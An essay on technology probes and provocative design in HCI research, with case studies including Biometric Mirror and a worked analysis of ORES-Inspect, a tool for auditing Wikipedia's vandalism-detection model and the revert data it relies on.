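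Designers also choose **what to leave open**. Sengers and colleagues did not tell the couples what a click meant. DISCERN had a more definite purpose, but managers could use any part of it at any point or not at all. One manager filled a table with X's instead of scores during the meeting and described the result as a sort of heat map. If the tables had accepted only numbers, the researchers would not have seen this. But openness can put people off, so Sengers and colleagues advise giving them a familiar starting point.

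Researchers also have to decide **whose data the tool shows**. Participants have something at stake when it shows their own. In *The Labor of Storytelling*, the study of people with chronic illnesses, participants each brought a real situation in which they had struggled to explain their health to someone. Khadpe and colleagues used an invented company so that all the managers faced the same conflict and none had to reveal confidential matters about their staff. As a result, they could not find out whether managers would write down the reasoning behind their own decisions, which was part of their social-science aim.

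Invented data can also weaken a finding. The illness probe showed people four posts about experiences like theirs, as if from a patient community, but a language model had written them, which protected real patients' privacy. Participants said that such posts mattered to them because a person had lived through the experience, so their reactions to the invented posts are weak evidence of how they would respond to real ones.

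**What the tool records** should also follow from the aims. The server log for the Virtual Intimate Object showed that at least some couples clicked a lot, and by that standard the project was a success. The log could not show what the clicks meant to them, so Sengers and colleagues also had each person fill in a logbook every day. Khadpe and colleagues recorded the managers' meetings on video. A manager could have left a table in the saved spreadsheet empty because they disliked the table or ran out of time, but a recording can show what they did instead.

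The last choice is **what to leave out on purpose**. DISCERN left out automatic surveys and simulated colleagues because the managers had rejected them, and it replaced exact weights with four levels of importance. These omissions made the tool more acceptable. A team that wants to provoke reflection instead leaves out something people will miss, as Sengers and colleagues did when they reduced a couple's communication to one click.

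### Steps that people can see and correct

A chatbot that rewrites someone's story decides, out of sight, which facts matter, what the listener should hear and what to drop. The probe in *The Labor of Storytelling* separated these decisions so that participants could object to each one. The researchers interviewed 21 Americans with chronic illnesses for about 90 minutes each, and participants shared their screens and thought aloud while using the probe.

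A participant first described the situation to a chatbot. The probe then listed statements that a language model had extracted from the conversation, and the participant chose which to add to the model's "Knowledge Base". Next, the participant picked an audience, such as a doctor or an employer, and settings for tone and detail. The model wrote three versions of the story and estimated how well each suited the audience and how faithful it was to the original account. A panel headed "Didn't Fit" listed what the model had left out of each version and why.

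The separate steps made criticism more specific. One person used the "Didn't Fit" panel to work out whether the model had dropped something because of the current conversation or because of something it had learned about them before. Others wanted to take pieces from each of the three finished stories, delete or rearrange them, and keep their own wording, rather than choose one story. One participant objected to a workplace draft that mentioned their medication. The information was true, but the participant thought the model should have foreseen the possible consequences of disclosing it at work.

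Some participants also responded to the visible steps in a way the researchers had not expected. One felt "really understood and heard" on reading the extracted statements, another said that seeing them made the experience "more real", and a third found them empowering. The list was there for people to check, but these participants also found it persuasive. Someone who feels understood may check less carefully, so letting people review a step does not guarantee that they will review it critically.

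### Forms of provocation

Crisan and colleagues showed analysts charts with each film's genre label next to the genre that a model had supposedly predicted, and planted errors for them to find. *Dr. Strangelove*, a comedy, was listed as a predicted romance. They also allowed only one genre per film to see whether anyone would want to add another. Such comparisons can also lead people to question the labels themselves. *Die Hard* was labelled "Holiday" but its predicted genre was "Action", which counted as a mistake. Yet 60% of the participants considered it solely an action film, 35% thought it was both, and the rest were unsure. ORES-Inspect makes the same kind of comparison with real scores.

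A tool can also show people output that is usually hidden, as the "Didn't Fit" panel did. They normally see only what a system gives them and have no reason to ask about the rest. The panel works best when people care about what was left out, which is one reason to use their own stories.

When researchers leave out a function people expect, they learn from what people ask for. The couples who used the Virtual Intimate Object suggested adding sounds and a choice of colours or icons. These modest requests are weak evidence that a single click was nearly enough, because they came from only five couples, who had agreed to test an unusual device.

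A tool can also exaggerate a system's claims until people start to doubt them. Biometric Mirror, discussed below, assigned personality traits to strangers based on one photograph and then described what might happen to them as a result.

The logbook for the Virtual Intimate Object invited couples to disagree, even with the research itself. Sengers and colleagues asked them to rate how intimate, embarrassing and enchanting the device was, and to add two scales of their own. One person added "driving us apart" and gave it 4 out of 7. A researcher might ignore such a middling score on an ordinary questionnaire, but here the choice of scale was itself a criticism. The logbook also asked what the study was really about, and one person accused the team of "creating computer dependency". Sengers and colleagues took this as a sign that people were thinking critically, though they hoped it was good-natured.

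### Reflective design, provotypes and critical design

Researchers often mention technology probes alongside three other approaches that involve building objects to make people think. The approaches differ in purpose and in whether the object has to work and gather data.

| Approach | Purpose | Must the object work? | Must it gather data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology probe | Learn about people, test the technology and prompt ideas | Yes, reliably enough for people to use | Yes, usually through a log and interviews |
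| Reflective design | Help users and designers notice assumptions they hold without thinking | Usually, since people reflect while using it | Yes, and the designers show some of it to the users |
| Provotype | Bring out problems in how a particular group works now | Only well enough to try, so a mock-up may do | No, because the discussion it starts is the result |
| Critical design | Challenge what people take for granted about products | No, the idea may be enough | No |

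Reflective design is the approach closest to the technology probe, and Sengers and colleagues list building technology as a probe among its strategies. They define reflection as making people aware of habits and assumptions so that they can choose whether to keep them, and they expect designers to reflect as well as users. One of their projects was a handheld guide for an art museum. Such guides usually pass information from experts to visitors, but this one let each visitor design a personal mark and left it at every object the visitor looked up. Other people could then see who had been there, and one visitor who found a single mark wondered if it belonged to "a kindred spirit". The designers collected information from visitors, as they would with a probe, but their main aim was to change the experience of visiting a museum.

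The word "provotype" combines "provocation" and "prototype". Mogensen (1992), in *Towards a Provotyping Approach in Systems Development*, argued that people stop noticing how they work because they do it every day, so developers who only ask them about it will miss its problems. He proposed having people try doing the work differently. In a project with the Danish labour inspectorate, a researcher was demonstrating a prototype for recording inspectors' weekly travel when someone interrupted with "we don't do it that way". The group first tried to correct the prototype, then asked why they didn't do it that way, which started a discussion between two inspectors. Under the existing procedure, nobody could check where inspectors had been and when, but the new software would have made this possible.

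A developer building a prototype would treat the interruption as a fault to fix, but Mogensen wanted to know why it happened. The same object can be a prototype or a provotype, depending on whether the developer wants to improve it or learn about the work. Mogensen also suggested that a developer who doesn't yet know the field well can be useful, because an insider takes the same things for granted as everyone else in it.

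Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby describe critical design, in *Critical Design FAQ*, as "a position rather than a method". They recall in *Speculative Everything* that they coined the term in the mid-1990s because they were worried by the assumption that technology is always good and can solve any problem. Asked what critical design is for, they answer first, "To make us think." In this tradition, Bill Gaver and Heather Martin devised the Dawn Chorus, a bird feeder that trains wild birds to sing its owner's favourite songs. The idea can make people uneasy even if nobody builds the feeder.

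Sengers and colleagues warn that such designs can backfire. People may dismiss them as ridiculous, or miss the irony and take them as support for what the designer wanted to question. This happened with Biometric Mirror, although its purpose was clear to most people who wrote about it.

### Biometric Mirror

Wouters, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Biometric Mirror*, set up a large screen beside a library at the University of Melbourne for 50 days. They called it a "provocative demonstrator" rather than a probe, but it meets most of the requirements for one because it worked, had one main function, ran in a public place and logged its use. The main difference is that passers-by used it briefly, whereas the families in 2002 lived with their devices for weeks.

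The screen invited passers-by to see what computers knew about them. Anyone who agreed raised a hand, and a camera photographed their face. In plain text that looked like a programmer's console, the screen then listed the person's age and gender, each with a confidence level. After asking for consent again, it added twelve more results at three-second intervals, including race, attractiveness, kindness, aggressiveness, "weirdness", responsibility and emotional stability. People could stop at any time by covering their eyes or walking away.

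Finally, the screen showed a possible consequence, based on the trait the system was most confident about. People rated as aggressive were asked to imagine that the police had the data and were monitoring their every movement. Those rated as introverted read that recruitment agencies would exclude them from management jobs, and those rated as "weird" read that health professionals would urge them to have counselling.

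Wouters and colleagues trained the system's model on 2,222 photographs of American faces, which 1,274 people had rated for first impressions. Even a perfect model could therefore only have predicted what strangers would think of a face, not the person's actual personality. This one performed poorly, with a precision (the share of its labels that matched the raters') of 58.7% and a recall (the share of the raters' labels that it found) of 53.3%. Wouters and colleagues described most of the predictions as close to random. They deliberately kept the flaws, including a division into two genders and five races, because they wanted people to experience the kind of misjudgement real systems make.

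The screen recorded 798 interactions, about a third each from people alone, pairs and larger groups. In about 82% of them, people went through to the end. 77 people left when their age appeared and 13 when their attractiveness did. Age was one of the first results, so some of the 77 may simply have lost interest. During the first 21 days, three researchers also interviewed 40 people, 23 men and 17 women, for about six minutes each.

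Most interviewees had a narrow idea of where such systems are used. They mentioned policing, passports and crowd surveillance, and were mostly comfortable with these uses because they associated them with public safety. The results amused people, who laughed, photographed them and compared them with their friends' results. Nobody used the published contacts to complain.

Many people did not believe their results. They lost faith most often when the tool got their race wrong, which was fairly common because about 83% of the faces in the database were white. A man rated low on responsibility objected that he had been a carer for his disabled brother. Several people did believe their results. One argued that the result must be right because "computers are better than people at drawing such conclusions". Another wavered over the label of introvert and finally said, "I mean, I am, it depends."

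People also considered the consequences of a wrong result. One worried that an immigration officer might think they were aggressive, and another worried about losing a job offer for the same reason. A welfare worker argued that a computer would miss the subtleties that come out in conversation. Several wondered what the ordinary security cameras nearby were recording, and one suggested putting notices beside cameras to explain what they collect and why.

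The project attracted 155 online news articles in 20 countries, as well as interest from three recruitment companies and a supplier of face recognition technology. At least one recruiter wanted to use the algorithm in hiring. The researchers did not pursue these offers. Most journalists explained the project's ethical purpose, but some overseas reports said only that a university could now read personality from a photograph.

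Wouters and colleagues had expected comments on the division into two genders but received none. They suggested that a screen resembling real surveillance may have kept away the people whom surveillance harms most.

### Does the tool plant the opinion it records?

The most serious objection to provocative tools is that they can supply the views the researcher then records. If a tool tells people that they might lose a job because of an algorithm, and they later tell an interviewer the same thing, the researcher may have learned only that they remembered the message. This is a worse kind of reactivity than usual, because the designers chose the direction of any change in participants' views.

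Parts of the Biometric Mirror study fit the objection well. People talked about harm after the final screen described it, and they expressed concern about profiling only after the interviewers had told them that shops and recruiters use similar technology. These findings support the conclusion that people become concerned when they learn of these uses, but not that they were already worried. The tool may also have created the opposite opinion, since some visitors left believing a nearly random description of their character.

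*The Labor of Storytelling* cites an online experiment with 1,506 participants in which software shifted opinions in this way. Jakesch and colleagues had a language model make opinionated suggestions while people wrote, and the suggestions changed both what people wrote and the views they reported afterwards. This matters most for probes that contain a language model, because the model may favor one view without the researchers intending it.

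But a tool can't supply what only the participant knows. The welfare worker and the man who had cared for his brother were arguing from their own experience. Remarks like these are better evidence than remarks that repeat what the screen showed, so researchers should distinguish the two when they analyse the interviews.

Researchers can also defend a study in four ways.

Researchers can disclose their intent. Wouters and colleagues put the address of a project page on every screen after two colleagues raised ethical concerns during a pilot, which the team traced to a lack of public information. They also published articles explaining the project when it opened. Disclosure takes little effort, and researchers owe an explanation to people who have received a false description of themselves. But it does not remove the influence on people's reactions. The publicity brought visitors to the screen,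 and anyone who had read that it demonstrated a flawed technology already knew what reaction to expect. Explaining the full purpose afterwards avoids this problem, but participants still need to know enough beforehand to give consent.

Researchers can also make it as easy to agree with the system as to disagree. The consequences that Wouters and colleagues describe were all unwelcome, but they could have included some that benefited the person, such as getting a job because of a good score. This would take little work to build, although a more balanced tool will probably provoke fewer people. Providing a way to respond isn't enough by itself. When Sengers and colleagues first let museum visitors add comments to the guide, few did, and a common explanation was that they didn't think they had anything valuable to say. An interviewer can ask what the system got right as well as what it got wrong,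 which makes the answers less one-sided but doesn't show how much the tool influenced them.

Comparing what participants say with what they do is useful mainly for spotting politeness. All four managers in the DISCERN study said that the tool made objectives easier to express, but in the meetings two of them gave up on its tables and asked the team about their constraints. Someone who had only interviewed the managers would have missed how badly the tool suited their way of reaching agreement. The comparison takes little extra work if the study already has recordings or a log, though somebody has to go through them. It is less helpful when behaviour is ambiguous. Biometric Mirror's interviewees worried about companies keeping flawed data forever, yet the researchers received only one request to remove a session's data. Since walking away ended the session, others may have assumed that there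 was nothing left to delete. And if a tool has really changed someone's mind, their behaviour may change too, and will then match what they say.

Only a comparison with a neutral version can show how much difference the provocation made. Wouters and colleagues reported no such comparison, but their public screen would have allowed one. They could have left out the final scenario on alternate days and asked everyone the same questions. Such a comparison needs many participants, because 40 short interviews split between two versions would reveal only a large difference. A truly neutral version is also hard to make, since even a bare list of personality scores suggests that a face reveals personality.

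Khadpe and colleagues used ordinary Excel as their comparison, which was sensible because managers already worked with it. One manager reported being too busy building the table in Excel alone to get the information needed from the team. But there were only four managers, and they always used DISCERN first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the second decision. A comparison like this is probably not worth the effort for a study that only aims to collect ideas, but it is necessary when researchers want to claim that people hold a critical view of a system independently of the tool. An easier partial substitute is to ask about that view before showing the tool, as the FeedVis researchers did, though the questions themselves may make people wary.

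## A worked case: a probe for auditing Wikipedia's vandalism detector

Edits to Wikipedia go live at once, and volunteers look for the bad ones afterwards. All the language editions together receive about 290,000 edits a day. Halfaker and Geiger (2020), in *ORES*, estimated that reading them all would take 483 hours of work a day, even if volunteers went through ten a minute and caught only blatant vandalism. A reasonably good model can cut this to about 48 hours by picking out the most suspicious tenth for review. ORES did this job, and Levonian and colleagues built ORES-Inspect so that editors could check how well it worked.

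### How ORES scored an edit

ORES stands for Objective Revision Evaluation Service. Halfaker led its development at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that runs Wikipedia's servers. ORES hosted models for other people's software to use. By 2020 it had 110 models for 44 languages, including some that rated an article's quality or classified its topic. The model to audit for vandalism detection was the "damaging" model for English Wikipedia. A program sent ORES the number of an edit, and ORES returned the estimated probability that the edit was damaging, as a score from 0 to 1, usually in about a second.

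The model consisted of many small decision trees, each added to correct the errors of the earlier ones. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) reports that the developers trained such models on edits that volunteers had labelled by hand and on edits by established editors, which the developers assumed were harmless. The volunteers could not see who had made the edits.

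ORES scored edits but did not remove them. Most of the people who used its scores were patrollers, volunteers who check new edits. On Recent Changes, Wikipedia's running list of edits, patrollers could switch on filters that put a coloured mark beside any edit whose score passed a cut-off. Yellow meant "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging". The patroller then decided whether to revert the edit, which means restoring the page to an earlier state. A lower cut-off catches more vandalism but also marks more harmless edits, so the cut-offs were a compromise that varied between language editions and over time.

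Halfaker and Geiger published the results of a test of the English model on 19,445 edits, of which 743 were damaging.

| | ORES flagged it | ORES passed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging edits | 412 | 331 | 743 |
| Harmless edits | 713 | 17,989 | 18,702 |
| Total | 1,125 | 18,320 | 19,445 |

The 331 damaging edits that ORES passed are false negatives, and the 713 harmless edits that it flagged are false positives. ORES caught 412 of the 743 damaging edits, or 55%. Of the 1,125 edits it flagged, only 37% were damaging. (The published figure is 34%, probably because the developers adjusted for how common damage is in everyday editing.) Nearly two-thirds of the flagged edits were therefore harmless, although ORES flagged less than 4% of all harmless edits. These two figures differ so much because damage is rare.

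For the same reason, overall accuracy is a poor measure of this model. ORES classified 94.6% of the test edits correctly. A model that never flagged anything would have classified 96.2% correctly, but it would have been useless.

Whether 713 false positives are too many depends on who is judging. For a patroller, they are a few hundred unnecessary checks out of more than 19,000. But a newcomer whose first edit is wrongly marked in red may have it removed because of the mark.

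### Three barriers to an audit

Levonian and colleagues name three barriers to auditing a system like ORES. An auditor has to find a relevant sample of wrong predictions, determine whether they form a pattern, and convince the system's designers to fix it.

The damaging edits that ORES misses are hard to find. In the published test, 331 of the 18,320 edits that ORES passed were damaging, or about one in 55. Someone who read passed edits at random, at ten a minute, would find about eleven misses in an hour. False positives are much easier to find, since 63% of the flagged edits were harmless.

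An editor may notice that ORES passed an obvious insult on a short article. To tell whether this is part of a pattern, the editor needs to know whether ORES passes insults more often on short articles than on long ones. Few editors would know how to collect this evidence or have the time.

ORES-Inspect helps with these two barriers and leaves the third to discussion. Levonian and colleagues thought the developers of systems like ORES were eager to hear about problems, so good evidence would be most useful to them. Their team included Halfaker, the former lead developer of ORES, who by then had left the foundation for Microsoft. His knowledge of the model is an advantage, but his involvement also means that the audit tool did not come from outsiders.

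### Four steps

When editors first log in, a panel explains that ORES finds vandalism and that they can audit it in four steps: filter, focus, inspect and discuss.

In the first step, the editor chooses which edits to look at. They can filter by properties of the article (such as its category and length), the edit (such as its size), and the person who made it (such as whether they have an account). By default the tool shows edits by humans to ordinary articles. The panel suggests narrowing these to newcomers' edits or to pages about LGBT history.

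The data are 35.6 million edits to English Wikipedia from 2019, with the score that ORES gave each one at the time. Levonian and colleagues used 2019 because they could not get historical scores for later years. They say the data exclude edits by bots (automatic programs), but the panel includes a suggestion to look at bot edits, so an editor who follows it may find nothing.

The second step, focus, is central to the design. The tool compares each score with what the community did about the edit and offers the editor two kinds of disagreement. Unexpected Reverts are edits that ORES scored as harmless but somebody reverted, so they may be false negatives. Unexpected Consensus covers edits that ORES scored as damaging but nobody reverted within a year, so they may be false positives.

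| | Somebody reverted the edit | Nobody reverted it |
|---|---|---|
| ORES scored it as harmless | Unexpected Reverts: possible false negatives | Not offered; includes damage that ORES and the editors both missed |
| ORES scored it as damaging | Not offered; includes harmless edits that ORES flagged and somebody reverted | Unexpected Consensus: possible false positives |

In the third step, the editor reads individual edits and labels each one as damaging, described in the panel as "I would revert this", or not damaging. Labeling an Unexpected Revert as damaging means that ORES was wrong and the person who reverted the edit was right. For an Unexpected Consensus edit, the same label means that ORES was right and the community overlooked the damage.

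Finally, the editor opens a summary of their labels, counts how often ORES was wrong, and can take the result to the developers. The editor can also change the filters and repeat this with another group of edits, for instance to see whether ORES misjudges newcomers' edits more often than those of experienced editors.

To illustrate how much reading the second step saves, suppose, using invented rates, that people eventually revert 80% of the damaging edits ORES misses and 4% of the harmless edits it passes. In the published test, people would then have reverted 265 of the 331 misses and about 720 of the 17,989 harmless edits. If an auditor read only these 985 edits, roughly one in four would be a miss, compared with one in 55 among all the edits ORES passed. The auditor would never see the other 66 misses, because nobody reverted them.

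The gain is smaller for false positives, because even a perfect filter could only raise the yield from about six in ten to ten in ten. An editor who suspects ORES of being unfair to newcomers therefore needs the second step much less than one who suspects it of missing vandalism.

### An invented audit

Suppose an editor thinks ORES overlooks vandalism on short articles. They filter for short articles, choose Unexpected Reverts, label 50 random edits and judge 20 of them damaging. That is 40%, but another random 50 would probably give a different number. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50), or about 0.07. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 14 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 26% to 54%. The editor would need 200 labels to halve the margin.

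The editor's 40% is the share of damaging edits among those that ORES passed and somebody reverted, so it would be a mistake to report it as ORES's error rate on short articles. An error rate needs a different denominator. In the published test, misses made up 1.8% of the edits that ORES passed and 45% of all the damaging edits. The 45% happens to be close to the editor's 40%, which makes them easy to confuse.

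The editor can get closer to an error rate by counting how many edits match the filter. Suppose there are 100,000 edits to short articles, ORES passed 95,000 of them, and 2,000 of those are Unexpected Reverts. If 40% of the 2,000 are damaging, ORES missed about 800 damaging edits (between about 530 and 1,070, given the margin of error). Those 800 are less than 1% of the edits it passed. This figure is a minimum because it leaves out damage that nobody reverted. To estimate what share of all damage ORES missed, the editor would also need to know how much it caught. Most of that damage is in edits that ORES flagged and somebody reverted, a group the tool does not offer.

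The editor originally asked whether short articles fare worse than long ones, so they need a second group. If they label 50 Unexpected Reverts on long articles and judge 12 damaging, the difference between the groups is 16 points, with a margin of error of about 18, so they cannot rule out chance. This is a serious limit on a tool for volunteers, who may well feel that labelling 100 edits was thorough.

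Even in a larger sample, the share of damaging edits among Unexpected Reverts would depend on how people revert as well as on how ORES scores. If patrollers revert newcomers' harmless edits more readily than other editors', newcomers' Unexpected Reverts will include more harmless edits, and a smaller share will be judged damaging. ORES will then appear to miss less vandalism by newcomers, even if it treats everyone the same.

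The labels also depend on who gives them. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), a study of vandalism on Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, asked an experienced editor to mark 1,000 edits as "Keep", "Revert" or "Not Sure". The editor was not sure about 245 of them, and the researchers had to leave those out. Database edits may be harder to judge than article edits, but when an expert is unsure about a quarter of the cases, any audit should allow for doubt. ORES-Inspect's instructions mention only two labels, damaging and not damaging, so an editor in doubt must guess. Ten guesses among 50 labels could move the result by as much as 20 percentage points.

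### When the flag influences the revert

Reverts are a convenient proxy for whether an edit was vandalism because Wikipedia records every one of them. But people also revert edits because they disagree about content or dislike the wording. A more serious problem is that patrollers see the marks ORES produces, so a revert is partly a response to the score the auditor wants to check.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured how large this effect is. An edit that scores just above a cut-off is hardly any worse than one that scores just below it, but only the first gets a mark. If patrollers revert many more of the edits just above the line, the mark must be the cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design and use it, for example, to compare students who barely passed a test with students who barely failed. TeBlunthuis and colleagues applied it to 23 language editions between January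 2019 and March 2020, using only edits whose scores were within 0.03 of a cut-off. They counted an edit as reverted if somebody other than its author undid it within 48 hours.

| Cut-off | Chance of a revert just below it | Chance just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging (yellow) | about 5.6% | about 17% |
| Likely damaging (orange) | about 25% | about 47% |
| Very likely damaging (red) | about 73% | about 80% |

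On English Wikipedia, the mark roughly tripled the estimated chance of a revert at the yellow cut-off and nearly doubled it at the orange one. The estimates for the red cut-off are less certain, because bots on some editions automatically revert edits above it.

The study covers the same year as the data in ORES-Inspect, so the tool's users are examining records that include these effects. At the orange cut-off, about 75 of every 100 unmarked edits survived, compared with about 53 of every 100 marked ones. Without the marks, about 22 more of every 100 marked edits would have survived, and an auditor could have found them among the Unexpected Consensus edits. Because patrollers reverted them, ORES and the community now appear to agree. Near the cut-off, the marks removed nearly a third of the disagreements that the tool was built to find.

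How much this matters depends on whether the extra reverts were justified. If the 22 edits were vandalism that patrollers would otherwise have overlooked, the marks improved the record, and an auditor who saw those edits would have agreed with ORES. If they were harmless, they are the false positives that an auditor wants to find. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also counted reverts that a third person later undid. Among unregistered editors, these disputed reverts became slightly rarer just above the orange line (from 3.1% of reverts to 2.8%) and the red line (from 3.3% to 2.9%). For registered editors without a profile page, they found no clear change. This suggests that most of the extra reverts were no worse than usual. But few people check what happened to a newcomer's edit, so these counts could miss bad reverts that nobody noticed.

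Reverts also depended on who made the edit. Just below the yellow cut-off, patrollers reverted 13.5% of edits by unregistered people, who appear in the list only as an internet address, and 4.6% of edits by people with accounts. Just above it, they reverted 19.2% and 14.3%. Near the cut-off, then, an unmarked edit by an unregistered person was about as likely to be reverted as a marked edit by a registered one. The marks narrowed the gap between the two groups, which surprised the researchers because ORES was biased against unregistered editors. At the same cut-off, the marks widened the gap between registered editors with and without a profile page. Hill explains in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, a post on the blog copyrighteous (2026), that patrollers were already watching unregistered editors closely, so the marks mostly helped them notice damage by everyone else. Hill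 adds that Leijie Wang and Haiyi Zhu later replicated much of the study and found that differences between Wikipedia's communities may matter too.

This bias in the reverts can mislead someone using ORES-Inspect to find out whether the model is unfair to unregistered editors. Where patrollers are quick to revert harmless edits by unregistered people, the most unfair cases are those in which ORES flagged a harmless edit and a patroller then removed it. The tool counts these cases as agreement between ORES and the patroller, so it doesn't show them. The auditor sees only the harmless edits that survived, and could conclude that ORES is rarely unfair to unregistered editors.

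Having a person label each edit corrects errors in the revert data for the two groups, which is a good defence against the charge that the tool treats reverts as the truth. It can't correct for the edits that the tool leaves out. The labels may not be fully independent either, because the editor picks Unexpected Reverts or Unexpected Consensus before reading the edits and so already knows what ORES predicted and what other editors did. An editor who is unsure may side with the community. Mixing the two groups and hiding the score and outcome until the editor has labelled the edit would be an easy improvement. Adding some edits on which ORES and the community agreed would be a better one, although most of the labelling would then find no errors, which is the problem that the second step was meant to solve.

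### Is ORES-Inspect really a technology probe?

Of the five features of a probe, ORES-Inspect does well on functionality, because everything in it serves one activity, labelling edits. It records each person's labels, which researchers can then discuss with them. Levonian and colleagues don't describe a record of the filters that people tried and abandoned. That record would be at least as useful as the labels for learning how editors think about auditing, because it would show what editors suspected before they found any evidence.

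It fits the other features less well. Levonian and colleagues gave usability more weight than the 2003 rules suggest, designing the interface around four steps partly to make auditing manageable for ordinary editors. The tool also came late, as ORES had been in use for years, though having volunteers audit it with a dedicated tool was fairly new. And the team wanted to turn chance observations into "rigorous and useful audits", which is the aim of a product.

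Flexibility is the hardest feature to judge. The filters let editors choose what to investigate, and Levonian and colleagues could not have listed every suspicion an editor might have. The panel, however, defines an audit in advance as choosing a group of edits, labelling them as damaging or not, and counting the errors. Levonian and colleagues call the tool a provocation, but their stated purpose is to teach editors how to audit a model and how to turn a hunch into good evidence.

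The two purposes conflict. Suppose someone who has used the tool tells researchers that a fair audit should compare error rates for newcomers and experienced editors. Because the panel suggested that comparison, the researchers would learn that the person understood the instructions, but little about how they would have approached the task alone. Other editors may think the real issue is whether a patroller should see a red mark before reading an edit, or whether software should judge newcomers at all, but the tool has no filter or label for such objections.

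Still, a completely open tool would probably have taught the researchers less, because someone who faces 35.6 million edits without guidance is more likely to close the page than to invent a method. The guidance is acceptable in a study of which errors editors look for and how they decide what is damaging, but it is a problem if researchers want to learn what editors think an audit should be. In that case, they should ask before anyone sees the panel. They could also let people make up their own labels, which would take little programming.

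ORES was more open than the tool for auditing it. Halfaker and Geiger wrote that they had built the service as "a kind of cultural probe", so that Wikipedia's volunteers could find their own uses for machine learning. Volunteers could ask for new models, help choose the training data and write software that used the scores however they liked.

For each Unexpected Revert, the editor has to decide whether the model or a fellow volunteer made the mistake. This may be the most provocative part of ORES-Inspect, though the panel hardly mentions it. Levonian and colleagues wrote that the tool had already helped them reflect on how their own opinions about edits might differ from the consensus. Committed Wikipedians are probably less comfortable questioning the community's judgement than a model's.

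### No findings from editors yet

That remark about their own use is the closest the 2024 paper comes to a result. The paper reports a design and a plan, with no interviews with editors, no completed audits and no estimate of how often ORES was wrong for any group. In the version for the Wiki Workshop, a research meeting in June 2024, Levonian and colleagues wrote that they would interview editors and share audit results as they continued to develop the tool.

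No such results appear in the project's public record. The work began in January 2020, and the team started on ORES-Inspect a year later. The Ecosyste.ms index page for the project's code, *wiki-ores-feedback*, lists the workshop as the last event and the 2024 paper as the only publication. So anyone who cites ORES-Inspect as evidence of how editors think about auditing is citing a planned study rather than a finding. The project does provide a detailed example of how to design an audit tool, and its problems with sampling and reverts exist whether or not anyone has used it.

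One likely reason for the lack of results is that ORES was already being phased out. Wikimedia announced that it would move its models to a new system called Lift Wing and asked users to switch within five months. The old models would remain available there, but the team also had new ones, called Revert Risk. *Help migrate WikiLoop*, a request on Wikimedia's public task tracker, Phabricator, describes them as more precise replacements. The Revert Risk models predict whether somebody will revert an edit, while the old "damaging" model predicted whether volunteers would label it as harmful.

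Halfaker objected on a Wikimedia mailing list in September 2023 that reverts are a poor signal of damage and that patrolling tools can cause problems if they rely on them. Halfaker also had preliminary results in which Revert Risk did significantly worse than the old models for patrolling English Wikipedia. Luca Toscano of the machine learning team replied that the old models were still available, that nobody had asked for work on them in almost two years, and that most had never been retrained. Chris (2023), a colleague of Toscano's, added that after years of work the old approach of one model per wiki had covered only about 33 of some 330 wikis, whereas a language-independent model could serve all of them.

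This exchange makes the third barrier, persuading the developers, harder to overcome. Levonian and colleagues had good reason to expect the developers to welcome evidence about ORES. But by the time Levonian and colleagues presented the tool, the team in charge had decided not to develop the old models further, so an editor who found a clear pattern of errors would have been reporting a fault that nobody planned to fix. They pointed out that their approach also works for other models of the same family, but it would need new data to be useful for Revert Risk.

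The published evidence for one of the new models has a more serious form of ORES-Inspect's weakness. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, trained a model on six months of edits in 47 languages and tested it on the following week. Their main measure was the probability that a model ranks a reverted edit above an unreverted one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The new model scored 0.88 and ORES 0.84. But the test counted an edit as bad if somebody had reverted it, which favours a model trained to predict reverts. The new model can therefore score higher on this test and still be worse at finding damage, as Halfaker's preliminary results suggested.

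The same test included a crude rule that flags all edits by unregistered people and no others. It scored 0.75, partly because unregistered people do make more damaging edits and partly because patrollers are harder on them. A test based on reverts can't separate the two. Trokhymovych and colleagues found that ORES flagged edits by unregistered people at 20 times the rate for registered ones, though patrollers reverted them at only about 8 times the rate. The new model's ratio was 9.5, which is a large improvement if the reverts were fair, but if they weren't, the model reproduces the patrollers' bias more closely than ORES did.

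ORES scores did not disappear at once. A Wikimedia Phabricator list of faults from a February 2026 incident includes one in the ORES and Lift Wing system that stopped people from filtering Recent Changes.

Automoderator also uses Revert Risk. It automatically reverts edits whose score is high enough, as bots on some language editions did with ORES scores. In late 2025, a notice on the same tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Announce multilingual revert risk model for Automoderator at wikis already using Automoderator*, described a coming update that would let each community choose between two Revert Risk models. For the newer model, administrators could set the cut-off from 0.85 to 1, and the notice recommended starting high, for example at 0.99. According to the notice, the Ukrainian Wikipedia had turned Automoderator off after reviewing its false positives.

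On these wikis, an audit that treated reverts as the community's judgment would miss some of the model's errors, because Automoderator reverts edits based on the model's score. Every harmless edit it removed would look like a correct prediction unless somebody restored it. Researchers who adapt ORES-Inspect for Revert Risk would have to exclude Automoderator's reverts and have people label a random sample of them separately.

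## Running the study

Unlike the ORES-Inspect team, Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues took a probe through every step, from recruiting people to interviewing them. Their study, *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing*, was presented in October 2024 and looked at emotion recognition, software that guesses how a person feels, in this case from a picture of their face. Employers use it to assess job applicants and schools use it to monitor pupils. Critics argue that a facial expression is poor evidence of a feeling.

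The probe was a web form that worked on a phone. On the first page, participants gave their first name, photographed their face and their surroundings, and wrote a few words about what was happening and how they felt. On the second page, they saw how Morphcast, a commercial emotion recognition system, had read their face. They described the reading, rated its accuracy from 1 to 5 and wrote down their immediate reaction. Twenty-two people used the form for about a week, and the researchers then interviewed each of them for about an hour.

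The order of the two pages matters because participants put their feelings into words before they saw the software's reading, and could then compare it with their own account. If they had seen the reading first, someone labelled "sad" might have started to wonder whether they were sad.

### Whom to recruit

The stakeholders in an algorithmic system know different things about it, so the choice of participants limits what a study can find out.

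| Group | Example in emotion recognition | What they can tell researchers | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Someone who tracks their own moods with an app | Whether the readings are believable and useful from day to day | What it is like to be unable to switch the system off |
| People affected | A job applicant whose video interview the software scores | How a wrong reading feels and what it could cost them | How much weight the employer gives the score |
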